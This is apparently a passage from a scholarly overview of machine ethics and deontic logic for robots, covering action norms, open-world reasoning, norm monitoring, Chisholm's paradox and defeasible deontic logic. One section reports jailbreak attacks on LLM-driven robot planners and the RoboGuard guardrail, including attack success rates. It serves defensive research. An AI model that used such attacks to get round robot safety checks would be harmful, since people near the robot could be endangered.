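The fire-door rule concerns a state, the blocked door. Earlier work on norms in the situation calculus also concentrated on states, for example by permitting a vehicle to be in an intersection while the light is green. Claßen and Delgrande attach obligations to actions instead. They write actions as programs in GOLOG, a language built on the situation calculus. These programs can combine simple actions into sequences and choices, and can test whether a fluent is true. Claßen and Delgrande also add ways to express not doing an action and to describe how the agent does one. For instance, moving a vase gently is a special case of moving it.

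A norm in their system has the form δ ⇒ γ, which means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ. They suggest the example of a household robot and a valuable antique vase. Slightly simplified, the robot ought not to move the vase, but if it does move it, it ought to do so gently. A procedure turns the norms into a rank for each action the robot might take next:

- 0 for anything other than moving the vase;
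- 1 for moving it gently;
- 2 for moving it in any other way.

An action γ is obligatory, given δ, if it covers all the best-ranked ways of doing δ and no others. It is permitted, given δ, if every way of doing it is among the best-ranked ways of doing δ. So the robot is obliged to leave the vase alone, but given that it is going to move the vase, it is obliged to be gentle.

Most tasks take more than one action, so Claßen and Delgrande add up the ranks along each plan and prefer the plan with the lowest total. They also show how to store the running total as an ordinary fluent, so an existing planner can minimise it without special software for obligations.

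The sum can give odd results, though. If the robot has to dust under the vase, lifting it gently and putting it back gently gives a total of 2, but so does one rough shove, so the planner ranks the two plans equally. Claßen and Delgrande present the sum as only one of several options, and they report another problem themselves. From the norms "do not eat with your hands" and "if you eat pizza, use your hands", the ranking implies that one generally ought not to eat pizza, although neither norm forbids it. They trace this to the ranking method, which other researchers designed for reasoning about what is normal, not about what is right.

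Norms can also concern the order of actions. For example, if you are going to help your neighbours, you ought to tell them first. In the 2020 system the telling must come immediately before the helping, so it does not cover someone who calls in the morning and helps in the afternoon. The follow-up by Claßen and Delgrande, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, adds a simple notion of intention, so that a norm can refer to an action the agent has committed to doing later. It also explains why a logic of obligations needs preconditions, which the earlier paper left out for simplicity. If helping requires supplies, for instance, the agent may have to go to the hardware store before it can meet its obligation.

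### "False" and "not known"

The 2020 paper also excludes cases in which the agent does not know whether a condition in a norm is true. For any proposition p, the available facts may imply p, imply ¬p, or imply neither. A labelling function cannot represent the last case, because any proposition it does not list counts as false. This convention is called the closed-world assumption. An open-world description leaves unlisted propositions unknown.

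Under the closed-world assumption, the verdict can depend on which of two opposite predicates the designers chose. With the logic-programming version of the curtains rule, the robot keeps the curtains closed when there is no information on whether a calm user is dressed, but only because the rule's predicate is "dressed". If the designers had chosen "undressed" instead, the robot would open them.

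Designers can use this to protect the cyclist hidden behind the parked van. They could make the permission to turn depend on a proposition "clear", which the perception software adds only once it has seen the whole turning path and found it empty. Turning would then not be permitted while the van blocks the view. But there isn't always a cautious option. If the user is undressed and the robot can't tell whether she is highly distressed, either opening the curtains or keeping them closed could be wrong.

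The closed-world assumption can even produce a contradiction. In the miners' puzzle from philosophy, ten miners are trapped in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. The prover can't derive that they are in A, so it concludes that they are not in A. It concludes in the same way that they are not in B, which contradicts the premise that they are in one of the two. Without the closed-world assumption, the prover derives neither location, and a rule such as "block the shaft where the miners are" yields no instruction.

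The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. Both shafts are about to flood, and there are only enough sandbags to block one. If the rescuers block the miners' shaft, all ten miners survive, and if they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, nine survive. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) introduces Deontic Action Model Logic for such choices. It gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, averages the numbers over the possibilities the agent cannot rule out, and makes the action with the highest average obligatory. Blocking shaft A scores (10 + 0)/2 = 5, and so does blocking B. Blocking neither scores 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither, although this would be wrong for anyone who knew where the miners were.

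Cignarale's other example shows how information changes an obligation. Alice is choosing between two drugs for a patient. The first works almost every time, but never for people with a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time, with or without the allergy. Alice does not know whether the patient is allergic, so the first drug scores 50 and the second 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that he is allergic. If Alice knew this too, she would be obliged to give the second drug. In the logic, it follows that Bethany ought to tell her.

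The score of 50 comes from treating an allergy and no allergy as equally likely. If only 5% of patients had the allergy, the first drug would score 95, and the second would be better only if the probability of an allergy exceeded 60%. Cignarale plans to add probabilities in later work. Cignarale also leaves permissions and prohibitions for later, so the logic cannot yet produce the set of actions a robot may take. Applying it to law would also require numbers that statutes rarely contain, such as how much worse it is to endanger a cyclist than to hold up traffic.

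### Actions that nobody observed

A robot may also fail to see what other agents have done. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) studied how this affects the detection of violations. In their example, three robots serve six offices, and a norm forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot occupies. A monitoring program watches through cameras that cover only some of the corridors. It keeps an open-world description, which records what is known to be true or false and treats the rest as unknown.

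At the start, robot r1 is in office a, r2 in d and r3 in e. Then r1 moves to b in front of a camera, while r2 and r3 move into a along corridors without cameras. Both r2 and r3 have broken the norm because r1 was in a when they set off, but the cameras record only r1's lawful move. A camera then records r3 leaving a. Because r3 began in e and makes one move per step, the monitor can infer that r3 moved from e to a, which was forbidden. Sometimes the monitor can detect a violation without identifying the robot's move, because every move open to the robot was forbidden.

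Criado and Such ran simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots that moved at random. The table gives the share of violations detected by a monitor that uses only the moves it sees, and by one that also reconstructs the missing moves:

| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

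Reconstruction helps a great deal here, but it assumes that only the robots' actions change the situation. If people carried robots from one office to another, the monitor could report a robot for a move it never made. The figures also come from a fast approximate method. An exhaustive search for the missing moves takes exponential time, so Criado and Such could run it only on small buildings.

### Letting a language model apply general rules to a map

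In all these systems, people choose the propositions in advance and write the norms that link them to legal or moral terms. This becomes unmanageable for a rule as general as "do not harm humans", because almost any object could be relevant. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a language model to do this instead. Their system, RoboGuard, supervises robots whose plans come from another language model. That model can make mistakes, and malicious users can sometimes trick it into producing harmful plans.

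RoboGuard receives a few general rules and a map that the robot updates as it moves. The map lists regions, the paths between them, and the objects and people in them. In a step called grounding, a language model applies each rule to the map and writes temporal-logic constraints on particular actions. If going to region 2 would endanger someone there, the constraint might be G(¬goto(region 2)), which means the robot must never go there. The model never receives the users' instructions, so a malicious user can't easily use them to make it ignore a rule. A conventional program then checks the proposed plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it violates them.

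In simulation, the unprotected robot carried out unsafe plans in over 92% of trials when given harmful instructions designed to get past the planner's own safeguards. With RoboGuard, it did so in below 3% of trials and still completed all the safe tasks. When attackers had access to RoboGuard's internal workings, about 5% of their attempts succeeded. In a smaller set of trials with a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan.

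Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking program always produces a "safe" plan, meaning one that satisfies the constraints. The failures therefore came from the language model, which sometimes left out a constraint it should have written. In some trials, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool, in effect supplying the constitutive norm that a hammer counts as a weapon in this context. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the constraints, the share of successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The tests used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably miss fewer of these norms. But the model writes new constraints while the robot is working, so no lawyer or engineer can review them beforehand, as they could a fixed rule base.

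RoboGuard also depends on the map being accurate. In one trial with a harmful instruction about a person, the map showed no people at first, so the model wrote no constraints and the robot was free to explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint and blocked the plan. If the robot's perception software had missed the person, the rule against harming humans would have produced no constraint to protect them.

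## Standard deontic logic and the contradiction it produces after a violation

A prover needs a logic to determine which verdicts follow from the rules and facts. The choice of logic matters most when somebody has already broken a rule. In standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, a surgeon's failure to operate can make it provable that a hospital robot may switch off a patient's life support.

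### Axioms and ideal worlds

McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace deontic logic as an academic discipline to a paper that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. The system now known as standard deontic logic (SDL) adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic. Bringsjord and colleagues give it three axioms:

- A1: every tautology, meaning every formula that is true whatever the truth values of its parts, such as p ∨ ¬p;
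- A2: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q));
- A3: O(p) → ¬O(¬p).

Standard deontic logic has two rules of inference: modus ponens, and the rule that if p is a theorem, then so is O(p). A theorem is a formula that can be proved without any premises about the world, so we can't use the second rule to go from "the patient is in pain" to "the patient ought to be in pain".

A2 lets us derive an obligation from other obligations. If the medicine ought to arrive, and it ought to be that if the medicine arrives, a record is made, then a record ought to be made. Under A3, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Since P(p) is defined as ¬O(¬p), A3 also means that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

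Logicians usually interpret SDL in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Kowalski and Satoh set out this interpretation in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory in the first world is true. O(p) is true if p is true in all the ideal worlds, and P(p) is true if p is true in at least one of them. A3 then requires every world to have at least one ideal world.

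Some of the derived obligations are odd. If a robot delivers the medicine in every ideal world, then in every ideal world it either delivers the medicine or throws it away. So from O(deliver) the prover can derive O(deliver ∨ throw away). This is Ross's paradox, originally about posting or burning a letter. Kowalski and Satoh think it confuses deriving an obligation with satisfying one, and this seems right, since O(deliver) still holds and throwing the medicine away would violate it. But the software has to distinguish the two, because a program that picked any derived obligation and satisfied it in the easiest way would sometimes throw the medicine away.

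### Obligations that belong to an agent

The formula O(p) concerns a state of affairs and does not specify an agent or action. If a ward has two robots and the premise is that the patient in bed 3 ought to have her medicine, one cannot derive in SDL that either robot ought to give it to her. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic for several agents, which the philosopher John Horty developed and Murakami axiomatised in 2004. It adds two operators, which one can write as Does(i, p), for "agent i sees to it that p", and Ought(i, p), for "agent i ought to see to it that p".

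*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) illustrates the operators with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a British road. Each can keep left or keep right, which gives four possible outcomes. If Jade keeps left, two remain, one for each of Kai's choices. She sees to it that p if p is true in every outcome her choice leaves open. So she sees to it that she rides on the left, but not that they avoid a collision, because Kai may keep right.

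The model also marks the best choices for each agent, in this case keeping left. Ought(i, p) is true if p is true in every outcome of agent i's best choices. Jade ought to keep left, but it is false that she ought to see to it that there is no collision, since she can't guarantee that alone. If both agents keep left, as they ought to, they won't collide. In this logic "ought implies can" is a theorem, so an agent who ought to see to something always has a choice that guarantees it.

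*Agency and obligation* (Horty 1996) bases what an agent ought to do on dominance, a way of comparing choices taken from decision theory. One choice dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in at least one case. Suppose a robot can carry a drug to the ward in five minutes, or send it through a pneumatic tube, where it will either arrive in one minute or get stuck. If the only ideal world is the one with the best outcome, in which the drug arrives by tube, then by SDL it ought to be that the robot uses the tube. But carrying the drug is better if the tube jams, so under Horty's account neither choice dominates the other and the robot has no duty to use the tube. *Agency and deontic logic* (Horty 2001) develops this difference between what an agent ought to do and what it ought to be that the agent does. Horty's account is the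 better one for a robot that cannot control whether the tube jams.

### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues test their method on an imagined intensive care unit in 2020, which was 14 years in the future when they wrote. Robot R1 looks after H1, a patient on life support who should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, whose condition is fair but who is in extreme pain, and the drug that controls it is very costly. The example considers two actions:

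- *term*: R1 ends H1's life support without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them;
- *delay*: R2 delays H2's pain medication to save the hospital money.

Four ethical codes are candidates for governing the robots. Two of them are named O and O*, and these names are unrelated to the operator O.

| Code | Obligations if the code is in force |
|---|---|
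| J | Ought(R1, term) |
| J* | Ought(R1, term) and Ought(R2, delay) |
| O | Ought(R2, ¬delay) |
| O* | Ought(R2, ¬delay) and Ought(R1, ¬term) |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, and O is closer to common sense. In the paper's English explanation of J*, R1 must delay the drug, but in the formula, which is all the prover uses, R2 must delay it.

The premises also rank the four possible outcomes. Bringsjord and colleagues show the ranks with plus and minus signs, adding exclamation marks for emphasis, because readers might mistake numbers for measurements of utility.

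| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the drug on time | +!! |
| keeps life support on | delays the drug | − |
| ends life support | gives the drug on time | −! |
| ends life support | delays the drug | −!! |

So far nothing connects what the robots ought to do with what they will do. For this, the paper assumes that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has that obligation:

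Ought(R, Ought(R, p)) → Does(R, p).

In Lyon and van Berkel's version of the logic, Ought(R, p) is true either in all the outcomes possible at a given moment or in none, so every obligation is stringent. The assumption therefore means that the robots do everything they ought to do, not just that they fulfil a few especially serious duties.

For each code, Bringsjord and colleagues ask whether the best outcome, +!!, follows from it. Under O*, R1 ought not to end life support and R2 ought not to delay the drug. Both are assumed to comply, so the first row of the table gives +!!. Under O, R2 gives the drug, but no premise rules out R1 ending life support, so there is a counter-model in which R1 ends it. Under J and J*, R1 ends life support. Therefore +!! follows from O* but not from the other three codes. The paper explains how readers can check this with a standard first-order prover, and other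 researchers later reran the example with a prover called Hyper.

The proof shows that if O* is in force and the robots obey it, the outcome is the one marked +!!. It doesn't show that O* is the right code. The paper describes a procedure that seems to select O*, in which one supposes each code in turn and chooses the one that leads to the best outcome, but the result depends entirely on how the outcomes are ranked. A supporter of J* might give +!! to the outcome in which R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug, because five people get organs and the hospital saves money. J* would then be the only code that leads to the +!! outcome. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of code to human overseers, who have in effect made it once they have ranked the outcomes.

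The proof also does not depend on the patients' condition. A second dose from R2 might kill H2 if a nurse has just given her the drug, but the prover would still derive +!!, because no premise mentions earlier doses.

### The surgeon who does not operate

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that even if hospital robots never fail, the people who work with them will. Their requirements for robots do not cover what to do after somebody violates an obligation. These cases need contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect when another obligation has been violated.

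Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard these are to express. In the paper's hospital version of his example, Jones is a surgeon, s means that he performs life-saving surgery, and t means that he tells the patient he is going to. The premises are:

1. O(s): Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. ¬s → O(¬t): if he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
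4. ¬s: he doesn't perform it.

The prover can now reason as follows:

5. O(s) → O(t), from line 2 by A2 and modus ponens.
6. O(t), from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O(¬t), from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
8. ¬O(¬t), from line 6 by A3 and modus ponens.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, yet the situation they describe is possible. Bringsjord and colleagues think it has probably happened in some hospital.

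The first two premises imply that Jones operates and tells the patient in every ideal world, while the other two imply that he doesn't tell the patient in any of them. The third premise was meant to describe the best that Jones can do once he has failed to operate, but SDL has only one set of ideal worlds, and he operates in all of them.

Rewriting either conditional removes the contradiction, but the rewritten premise then follows from another premise and adds nothing. If the third premise becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from O(s). Worse, the prover still derives O(t) and no longer derives O(¬t), so Jones ought to promise the patient an operation that he isn't going to perform. If the second premise becomes s → O(t) instead, it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't operate. "If he operates, he ought to keep it from the patient" would follow from the same fact. The Internet Encyclopedia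 of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same choice for SDL and similar systems, in which the premises often either contradict each other or are not independent.

Adding agents doesn't remove the contradiction either. In Horty's logic, A2 and A3 are also valid for Ought(i, p), since every agent has at least one best choice. Replacing O with Ought(Jones, ...) throughout the eight lines therefore produces the same contradiction.

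### How one contradiction permits everything

In classical logic, a contradiction proves every formula. Suppose the prover has both A and ¬A, and let X be any formula. From A it can derive "A or X", and since ¬A excludes A, X follows. If A is O(¬t) and X is P(term), the prover can derive from the premises about Jones that ending H1's life support is permitted, although none of those premises refers to H1, R1 or life support.

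They also prove that ending it is both forbidden and obligatory, so the robot's behaviour depends on what its software checks for. Bringsjord and colleagues want a robot to act only when it has a proof that the action is permissible. After Jones's failure, every action is provably permissible. If the software instead blocked every provably forbidden action, it would block everything, and R2 could not bring H2 her painkiller. Blocking everything is usually safer than allowing everything, but not when a patient depends on the robot.

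Designers could make the software check the premises for consistency first. Lyon and van Berkel published the first proof-search procedure for Horty's logic that is guaranteed to finish with either a proof or a counter-model. They assume consistent premises when they use it to work out an agent's duties, but note that the same kind of search can test for consistency. Such a check would stop R1 from acting on a proof derived from inconsistent premises. It would not settle whether Jones should speak to his patient, and the robot would get no verdicts until somebody changed the premises.

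Contradictions can also arise when nobody has violated an obligation. If two alarms sound at once and R2 ought to go to both patients but can't, A3 makes the premises inconsistent. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) discusses inconsistency in another setting, where one agent has to solve an ethical problem using reports from many others.

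Dropping A3 would let O(t) and O(¬t) both be true without a contradiction, but together they would still imply O(x) for any x. This follows from A2 and the rule for theorems, because t → (¬t → x) is a tautology. R1 would then be obliged to end H1's life support and also obliged not to.

A weaker language avoids this. *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic* (Lokhorst, 1996) treats "obligatory" and "forbidden" as ordinary predicates that apply to names of actions, much as "red" applies to things. The idea came from DX, a program that Ronald Lee wrote in Prolog. In Lokhorst's basic system no axioms connect the predicates, so telling the patient can be both obligatory and forbidden, and nothing follows about life support. But the system also can't represent complex actions, such as telling the patient if one operates, so it can't express Chisholm's second premise. Lokhorst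 then adds complex actions and further axioms until the system contains SDL, which brings back Chisholm's contradiction.

### Obligations with a condition built in

Other repairs add time. Jones's duty to operate lasts only until he fails to operate, and a new duty not to mislead the patient then replaces it. This works for Jones, but Kowalski and Satoh repeat an objection that it can't handle cases in which nothing changes between the two duties. For example, the household robot ought to leave the antique vase alone, but if it does move the vase, it ought to do so gently. Both duties apply to the same movement at the same time, and since a gentle move is still a move, SDL derives that the robot ought to move the vase.

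Dyadic deontic logic takes the conditional form O(q|p) as basic instead of O(p). It ranks worlds, and O(q|p) is true if q is true in the best of the worlds where p is true. For the surgeon, the best worlds are those where he operates and tells the patient. Worlds where he does neither are worse, and worlds where he tells the patient but doesn't operate are worse still. So t is obligatory given s, and ¬t is obligatory given ¬s. There is no contradiction, because the two obligations concern different sets of worlds.

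The price is that the prover can no longer go from O(¬t|¬s) and the fact ¬s to a plain O(¬t). If it could, the contradiction would return, since O(t) is still true of the best worlds overall. But a robot needs a plain verdict. Its designers can get one by putting the known facts into the condition and asking what is obligatory given all of them, and they must then decide which facts count as settled. If Jones is late but could still operate, putting ¬s into the condition excuses him too early. It even makes ¬s obligatory, because ¬s is true in all the worlds that remain. (Defeasible deontic logic instead keeps the step to a plain verdict and lets one rule block another.)

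Some dyadic logics also derive obligations that nobody intended. Kowalski and Satoh give the example of two rules of etiquette: don't eat with your fingers, but if you are served cold asparagus, eat it with your fingers. It follows that you ought not to be served cold asparagus. The ranking behind Claßen and Delgrande's norms had the same effect in the pizza example. Suppose a hospital robot ought not to enter patients' rooms at night, but ought to enter if the patient calls for help. In the best worlds the robot stays out, so no patient calls. It then follows that patients ought not to call for help, and a planner that tried to bring about whatever ought to be the case might disconnect the call buttons.

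Dyadic logic is not a complete solution, because contrary-to-duty paradoxes also arise within it, as van der Torre and Tan's analysis shows. Researchers have kept working on better conditionals. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes a later layered system for robots, in which the most expressive layer adds elements of conditional logic.

### Obligations as goals with a worse alternative

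Kowalski and Satoh drop the operator O from their premises. They replace "p is obligatory" with the goal "p or a sanction", and state separately that p is better than the sanction, which can be a punishment or any other worse result. The goals are sentences of ordinary first-order logic. A program looks for a set of assumptions, mostly about actions, that together with its existing beliefs makes all the goals true, and it prefers the best such set.

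Their version of Chisholm's case has a man who should go to help his neighbours, but the structure is the same for the surgeon. The goals are:

- s ∨ sanction 1;
- (s → t) ∨ sanction 2;
- (¬s → ¬t) ∨ sanction 3.

| What Jones does | Sanctions needed |
|---|---|
| operates and tells the patient | none |
| operates without telling the patient | 2 |
| neither operates nor tells the patient he will | 1 |
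| tells the patient he will operate, but doesn't | 1 and 3 |

The program ranks solutions with fewer sanctions higher, so at first the best solution is to operate and tell the patient. Once it is given the fact that Jones doesn't operate, it rules out the first two rows, and the best remaining solution is not to tell the patient. The goals never contradict each other, because the program can always satisfy them by accepting sanctions. If the designers add the goal "¬term or sanction 4", the best solution also excludes ending life support, whatever Jones has done, which SDL could not ensure.

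The method also gives sensible results when duties conflict. When two alarms sound, going to either patient incurs one sanction and going to neither incurs two, so the robot ought to go to one or the other. Because the preferences are separate from the goals, a robot that runs out of time can act on the best solution it has found so far.

But somebody has to supply those preferences from outside the logic. Unless the designers weight the sanctions, counting them treats misleading a patient as just as bad as refusing to operate on her. The approach also has no nested obligations or permissions, so its goals can't directly express the rule that a chair may permit others to use the copier, which DX can express. Kowalski and Satoh reply that a published standard for business rules has similar limits and still serves practical purposes, which is a fair answer for most of the rules a robot would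 need.

Kowalski and Satoh define O(p) as true when p is true in all the best solutions, and they define p as permitted when O(¬p) is not true. This gives only weak permission. An express permission can override a prohibition, such as one that lets authorised vehicles into a park closed to vehicles. The designers represent this kind of permission as an exception to the rule that imposes the sanction.

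The same definition has strange results after a violation. Once Jones has failed to operate, ¬s is true in every remaining solution, so it follows that he ought not to operate. If a man has been robbed and one ought to help him, it follows that he ought to have been robbed. Kowalski and Satoh answer that nobody needs to bring about what is already true, and that a program should satisfy its goals, not collect their consequences. This works for a robot that takes its actions directly from the best solution, but less well for one that uses a prover to check each action, because some of the "obligations" the prover returns will simply be facts.

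The protection against contradictions also covers only rules that have a worse alternative written for them. Suppose the designers consider ending life support unthinkable and write ¬term as a goal with no sanction attached. If a person then disconnects H1 and the robot records this as *term*, no solution satisfies the goals. Since there are no best solutions, every formula is, by the definition, true in all of them. Everything is then obligatory and nothing is permitted, not even reconnecting her.

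## Defeasible deontic logic: exceptions, priorities and duties after a violation

Standard deontic logic treats norms as premises, so any conclusion follows if they contradict each other. Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) treats norms as rules, and the prover doesn't draw a rule's conclusion when another rule blocks it. Lawyers read statutes in much the same way, applying a general prohibition until somebody points to an exception. The Pac-Man agent uses SPINdle, a prover for this logic.

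### What a defeasible theory contains

The input to the prover is a defeasible theory. Neufeld divides it into four parts:

- the facts, which come from the situation description;
- constitutive rules, which derive further facts, such as that a movement is unsafe;
- regulative rules, which oblige, forbid or permit;
- a superiority relation, written >, which ranks particular pairs of conflicting rules.

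A rule can be a strict rule, a defeasible rule or a defeater. If a strict rule a → b applies, b follows without exception. If a defeasible rule a ⇒ b applies, b follows unless there is evidence against it. A defeater a ⇝ b can stop a defeasible rule from proving the opposite of b, but it can't prove b.

Take the delivery robot that may not enter the ward at night unless a nurse calls. In slightly simplified notation, its rules are

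- night ⇒ O(¬enter)
- call ⇝ P(enter)

The defeater represents the strong permission, because it blocks the prohibition when a nurse calls. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this works only if the prohibition is defeasible. If it were strict, the robot would have to stay out even after a call.

An exception that permits an action can be written as a defeater, which removes the prohibition without creating an obligation. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) shows why an obligation ranked above the prohibition fails. Its example is a rule against U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that permits them. If the rule for the sign concludes that drivers ought to make a U-turn, and it outranks the prohibition, then everyone who reaches the sign has to turn round. With a defeater, drivers may still go straight on.

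### Three steps to an obligation

Governatori and colleagues also define when an obligation is defeasibly provable. Designers can list an obligation among the facts, and it then needs no proof. Otherwise the prover establishes O(q) in three steps:

1. It finds a rule for O(q), other than a defeater, that applies. A rule applies if each of its conditions is a fact or already has a proof.
2. It collects every rule for the opposite, whether that rule forbids q or permits the robot to omit it.
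3. It answers each of these opposing rules, either by showing that the rule doesn't apply or by finding an applicable rule for q that is stronger.

The same steps work for a prohibition, with ¬q in place of q. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes the steps as an argument, followed by the counter-arguments and their rebuttals. The proof fails if any counter-argument has no rebuttal.

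Only a rule that imposes an obligation can rebut a permission. Two permissions never conflict, because a robot may be permitted both to enter a room and to stay out of it.

The rule that rebuts a counter-argument can be different from the one that started the proof. Suppose a ward is under quarantine at night, and a nurse calls while the fire alarm is sounding. The designers have ranked the duty to answer calls above the ban on entering at night, and the duty to respond to alarms above the ban on entering during quarantine, and nothing else. Neither duty outranks both prohibitions, but each prohibition ranks below one of the duties, so the prover derives that the robot ought to enter. Governatori and colleagues describe such rules as a team. Designers who rank rules one pair at a time could easily fail to foresee this result.

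The paper proves that O(q) and O(¬q) can't both be provable if the facts are consistent and the superiority relation has no cycles. If both were provable, every applicable rule on each side would be overridden by a stronger applicable rule on the other. With finitely many rules, this is possible only if the superiority relation has a cycle. Designers who use strict rules must also make sure that these rules don't contradict each other or the facts.

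Conflicts also can't spread in DDL as they do in SDL. An obligation needs a rule that concludes it, so nothing Jones does about surgery implies an obligation about H1's life support. Conclusions are also single actions or their negations, so the duty to deliver the medicine can't imply a duty to deliver it or throw it away.

### Deriving the right turn

The four norms for the right turn, together with the two unstated premises, become six rules:

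| Name | Rule | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| *stop* | red ⇒ O(¬proceed) | Proceeding at a red light is forbidden |
| *turning* | O(¬proceed) ⇒ O(¬right) | Turning right counts as proceeding |
| *ahead* | O(¬proceed) ⇒ O(¬straight) | Driving straight on counts as proceeding (unstated) |
| *exception* | red, safe ⇝ P(right) | Turning right at a red light is permitted, if it is safe |
| *unsafe* | near → ¬safe | Moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe |
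| *default* | ⇒ safe | An action is safe unless something shows that it isn't (unstated) |

*Turning* and *ahead* are constitutive norms, but here they extend a prohibition from an abstract description to a concrete action. Neufeld and colleagues do the same for Pac-Man. If moving north counts as eating a ghost, a ban on eating ghosts implies a ban on moving north.

Suppose the light is red and the way is clear, so the only fact is "red". *Default* has no conditions, and nothing opposes it, so the prover derives "safe". *Stop* gives O(¬proceed), which makes both *turning* and *ahead* apply. *Exception* also applies, and it opposes *turning*. No rule for O(¬right) outranks *exception*, so the prover can't derive that turning right is forbidden, and the turn is strongly permitted. Nothing opposes *ahead*, so driving straight on is forbidden.

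Now a pedestrian stands 0.8 m from the turning path, and the labelling software adds the fact "near". *Unsafe* is strict, so it defeats *default*, and the prover derives ¬safe. *Exception* no longer applies because one of its conditions is missing. No applicable rule now opposes *turning*, so the prover derives O(¬right), and the car may not turn. Adding a fact has removed the conclusion "safe" and the permission that depended on it. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion.

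At a green light with the way clear, *stop* doesn't apply. The prover finds no proof of O(¬proceed), so *turning* and *ahead* don't apply either. Turning right and driving straight on are therefore both weakly permitted. Waiting is weakly permitted in all three situations.

The rules have a gap when the light turns green. If the pedestrian is still 0.8 m away, the prover derives ¬safe, but turning right becomes weakly permitted because safety is only a condition on *exception* and no rule forbids a movement for being unsafe.

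The designers also have to make the exception block the correct prohibition. Since turning right is a way of proceeding, they might write it as red, safe ⇝ P(proceed). This would block *stop*, so O(¬proceed) would have no proof, and the car could drive straight through the red light whenever its turning path was clear. The version in the table avoids this, but the prover still derives that proceeding is forbidden, even while the car makes a permitted turn that counts as proceeding. A program that checks only concrete actions such as "right" will give the correct verdict, but one that checks for violations of O(¬proceed) would report the turn.

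### When two rules clash without a priority

In an example from Governatori and colleagues, vehicles may not enter a park, but in an emergency they ought to:

- park, vehicle ⇒ O(¬enter)
- park, emergency ⇒ O(enter)

If a vehicle arrives in an emergency, both rules apply and neither has priority over the other. Each blocks the other's conclusion, so the prover derives neither O(enter) nor O(¬enter). Entering and staying out are therefore both weakly permitted.

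This is better than a contradiction, but it is less cautious than it looks, because deriving fewer obligations leaves the robot free to do more. For example, an ambulance could wait outside the park while somebody died inside without violating any obligation the prover derived.

The result is worse in the case of the two alarms. Suppose the designers write, for each alarm, that the robot ought to go to the patient whose alarm it is and ought not to go to the other. When both alarms sound, each rule conflicts with another of equal strength. The robot is then permitted to go to either patient, but also to stay where it is, which nobody would want.

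Researchers disagree about whether a permission should follow from conflicting norms at all. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins treat this as one of the choices that distinguish defeasible deontic logics, and suggest approaches suited to law. SPINdle gives an action the same tag when two rules clash over it as when no rule mentions it, but a designer can still detect the clash from the prover's log of which rules applied. If one applicable rule requires an action and another forbids it, and the prover returns no verdict, somebody has probably forgotten to set a priority between them.

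Lawyers often settle such clashes with general principles, for instance that a specific rule overrides a general one. In this logic the superiority relation is a list of pairs of rules, so the designers have to apply those principles themselves and write down the results.

### Chisholm's surgeon again

The sentences about Jones, which produced a contradiction in SDL, become three rules and a fact. As before, s means that he operates and t that he tells the patient he is going to:

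- ⇒ O(s)
- s ⇒ O(t)
- ¬s ⇒ O(¬t)
- ¬s

The prover derives O(s) because nothing opposes the rule ⇒ O(s). The rule s ⇒ O(t) doesn't apply, because s is not a fact. The rule ¬s ⇒ O(¬t) applies, and no applicable rule opposes it, so the prover also derives O(¬t). Jones ought to have operated, and since he hasn't, he ought not to say that he will.

DDL doesn't have the step from O(s) to O(t) that caused the trouble in SDL. O(s) and ¬s can both hold, because an obligation doesn't imply that anyone fulfils it. Together they represent a violation. None of the sentences is redundant either, because the prover for DDL doesn't derive rules from facts, whereas in SDL s → O(t) follows from ¬s.

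The result depends on how one translates the second sentence. A translator might read it as "if Jones ought to operate, he ought to tell the patient" and write O(s) ⇒ O(t). This rule applies because O(s) is provable, and it conflicts with ¬s ⇒ O(¬t). There is still no contradiction, but the prover can no longer derive either O(t) or O(¬t). The designers would have to rank ¬s ⇒ O(¬t) higher to derive O(¬t) again.

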